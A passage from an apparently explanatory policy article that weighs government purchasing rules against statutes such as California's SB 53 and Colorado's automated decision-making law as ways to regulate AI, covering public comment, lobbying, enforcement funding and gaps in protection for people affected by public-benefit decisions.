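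However, a trial only informs a later law if someone publishes the results, and Texas keeps its assessments confidential. Legislators built SB 53 on the work of an expert group and on frameworks that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, not on purchasing rules.

### Arguments against using purchasing

Purchasing rules get much less public debate than statutes. Colorado's attorney general had to consult the public on rules for the state's new law on automated decision-making, and published a revised draft on October 6, 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least a year before the rules took effect and for an estimate of their cost. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, testified at the October 26 hearing and, with two other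 groups, urged the state to strengthen the rules. Both sides' requests were public, whereas a change to California's purchasing manual is visible mostly to state buyers and their vendors.

One argument for using purchasing rules is that open debate gives well-funded opponents more chances to weaken a rule. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and Colorado's law lost its impact assessment requirement. But lobbyists also influence rules written out of public view, and the public is less likely to notice what they win. Purchasing offices could also hold comment periods, as the federal General Services Administration did for its draft AI clause.

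Enforcement of purchasing rules is uneven because each agency manages its own contracts and may not want to report a vendor it chose. A statute gives enforcement to fewer officials, but they may be busy. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of the state's new law, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has told businesses that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw. New York charges developers for the cost of oversight, which should provide steadier funding.

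The most serious objection is that purchasing rules do nothing for people whom private companies judge with AI. A contract's accuracy terms might help an applicant rejected by a state agency but would not help one rejected by a bank. The usual reply is that improvements made for the state also benefit other customers, but there is very little evidence of this so far.

The case for purchasing rules is stronger when governments make the decisions themselves. People who distrust a bank's software can try another bank, but they can't choose a different unemployment office. Private-sector laws can also miss government decisions. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds and don't cover public benefits, according to Zweifel-Keegan. For a Californian whose benefits depend on a score,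 the terms of the state's contract may matter more than those rules or SB 53.
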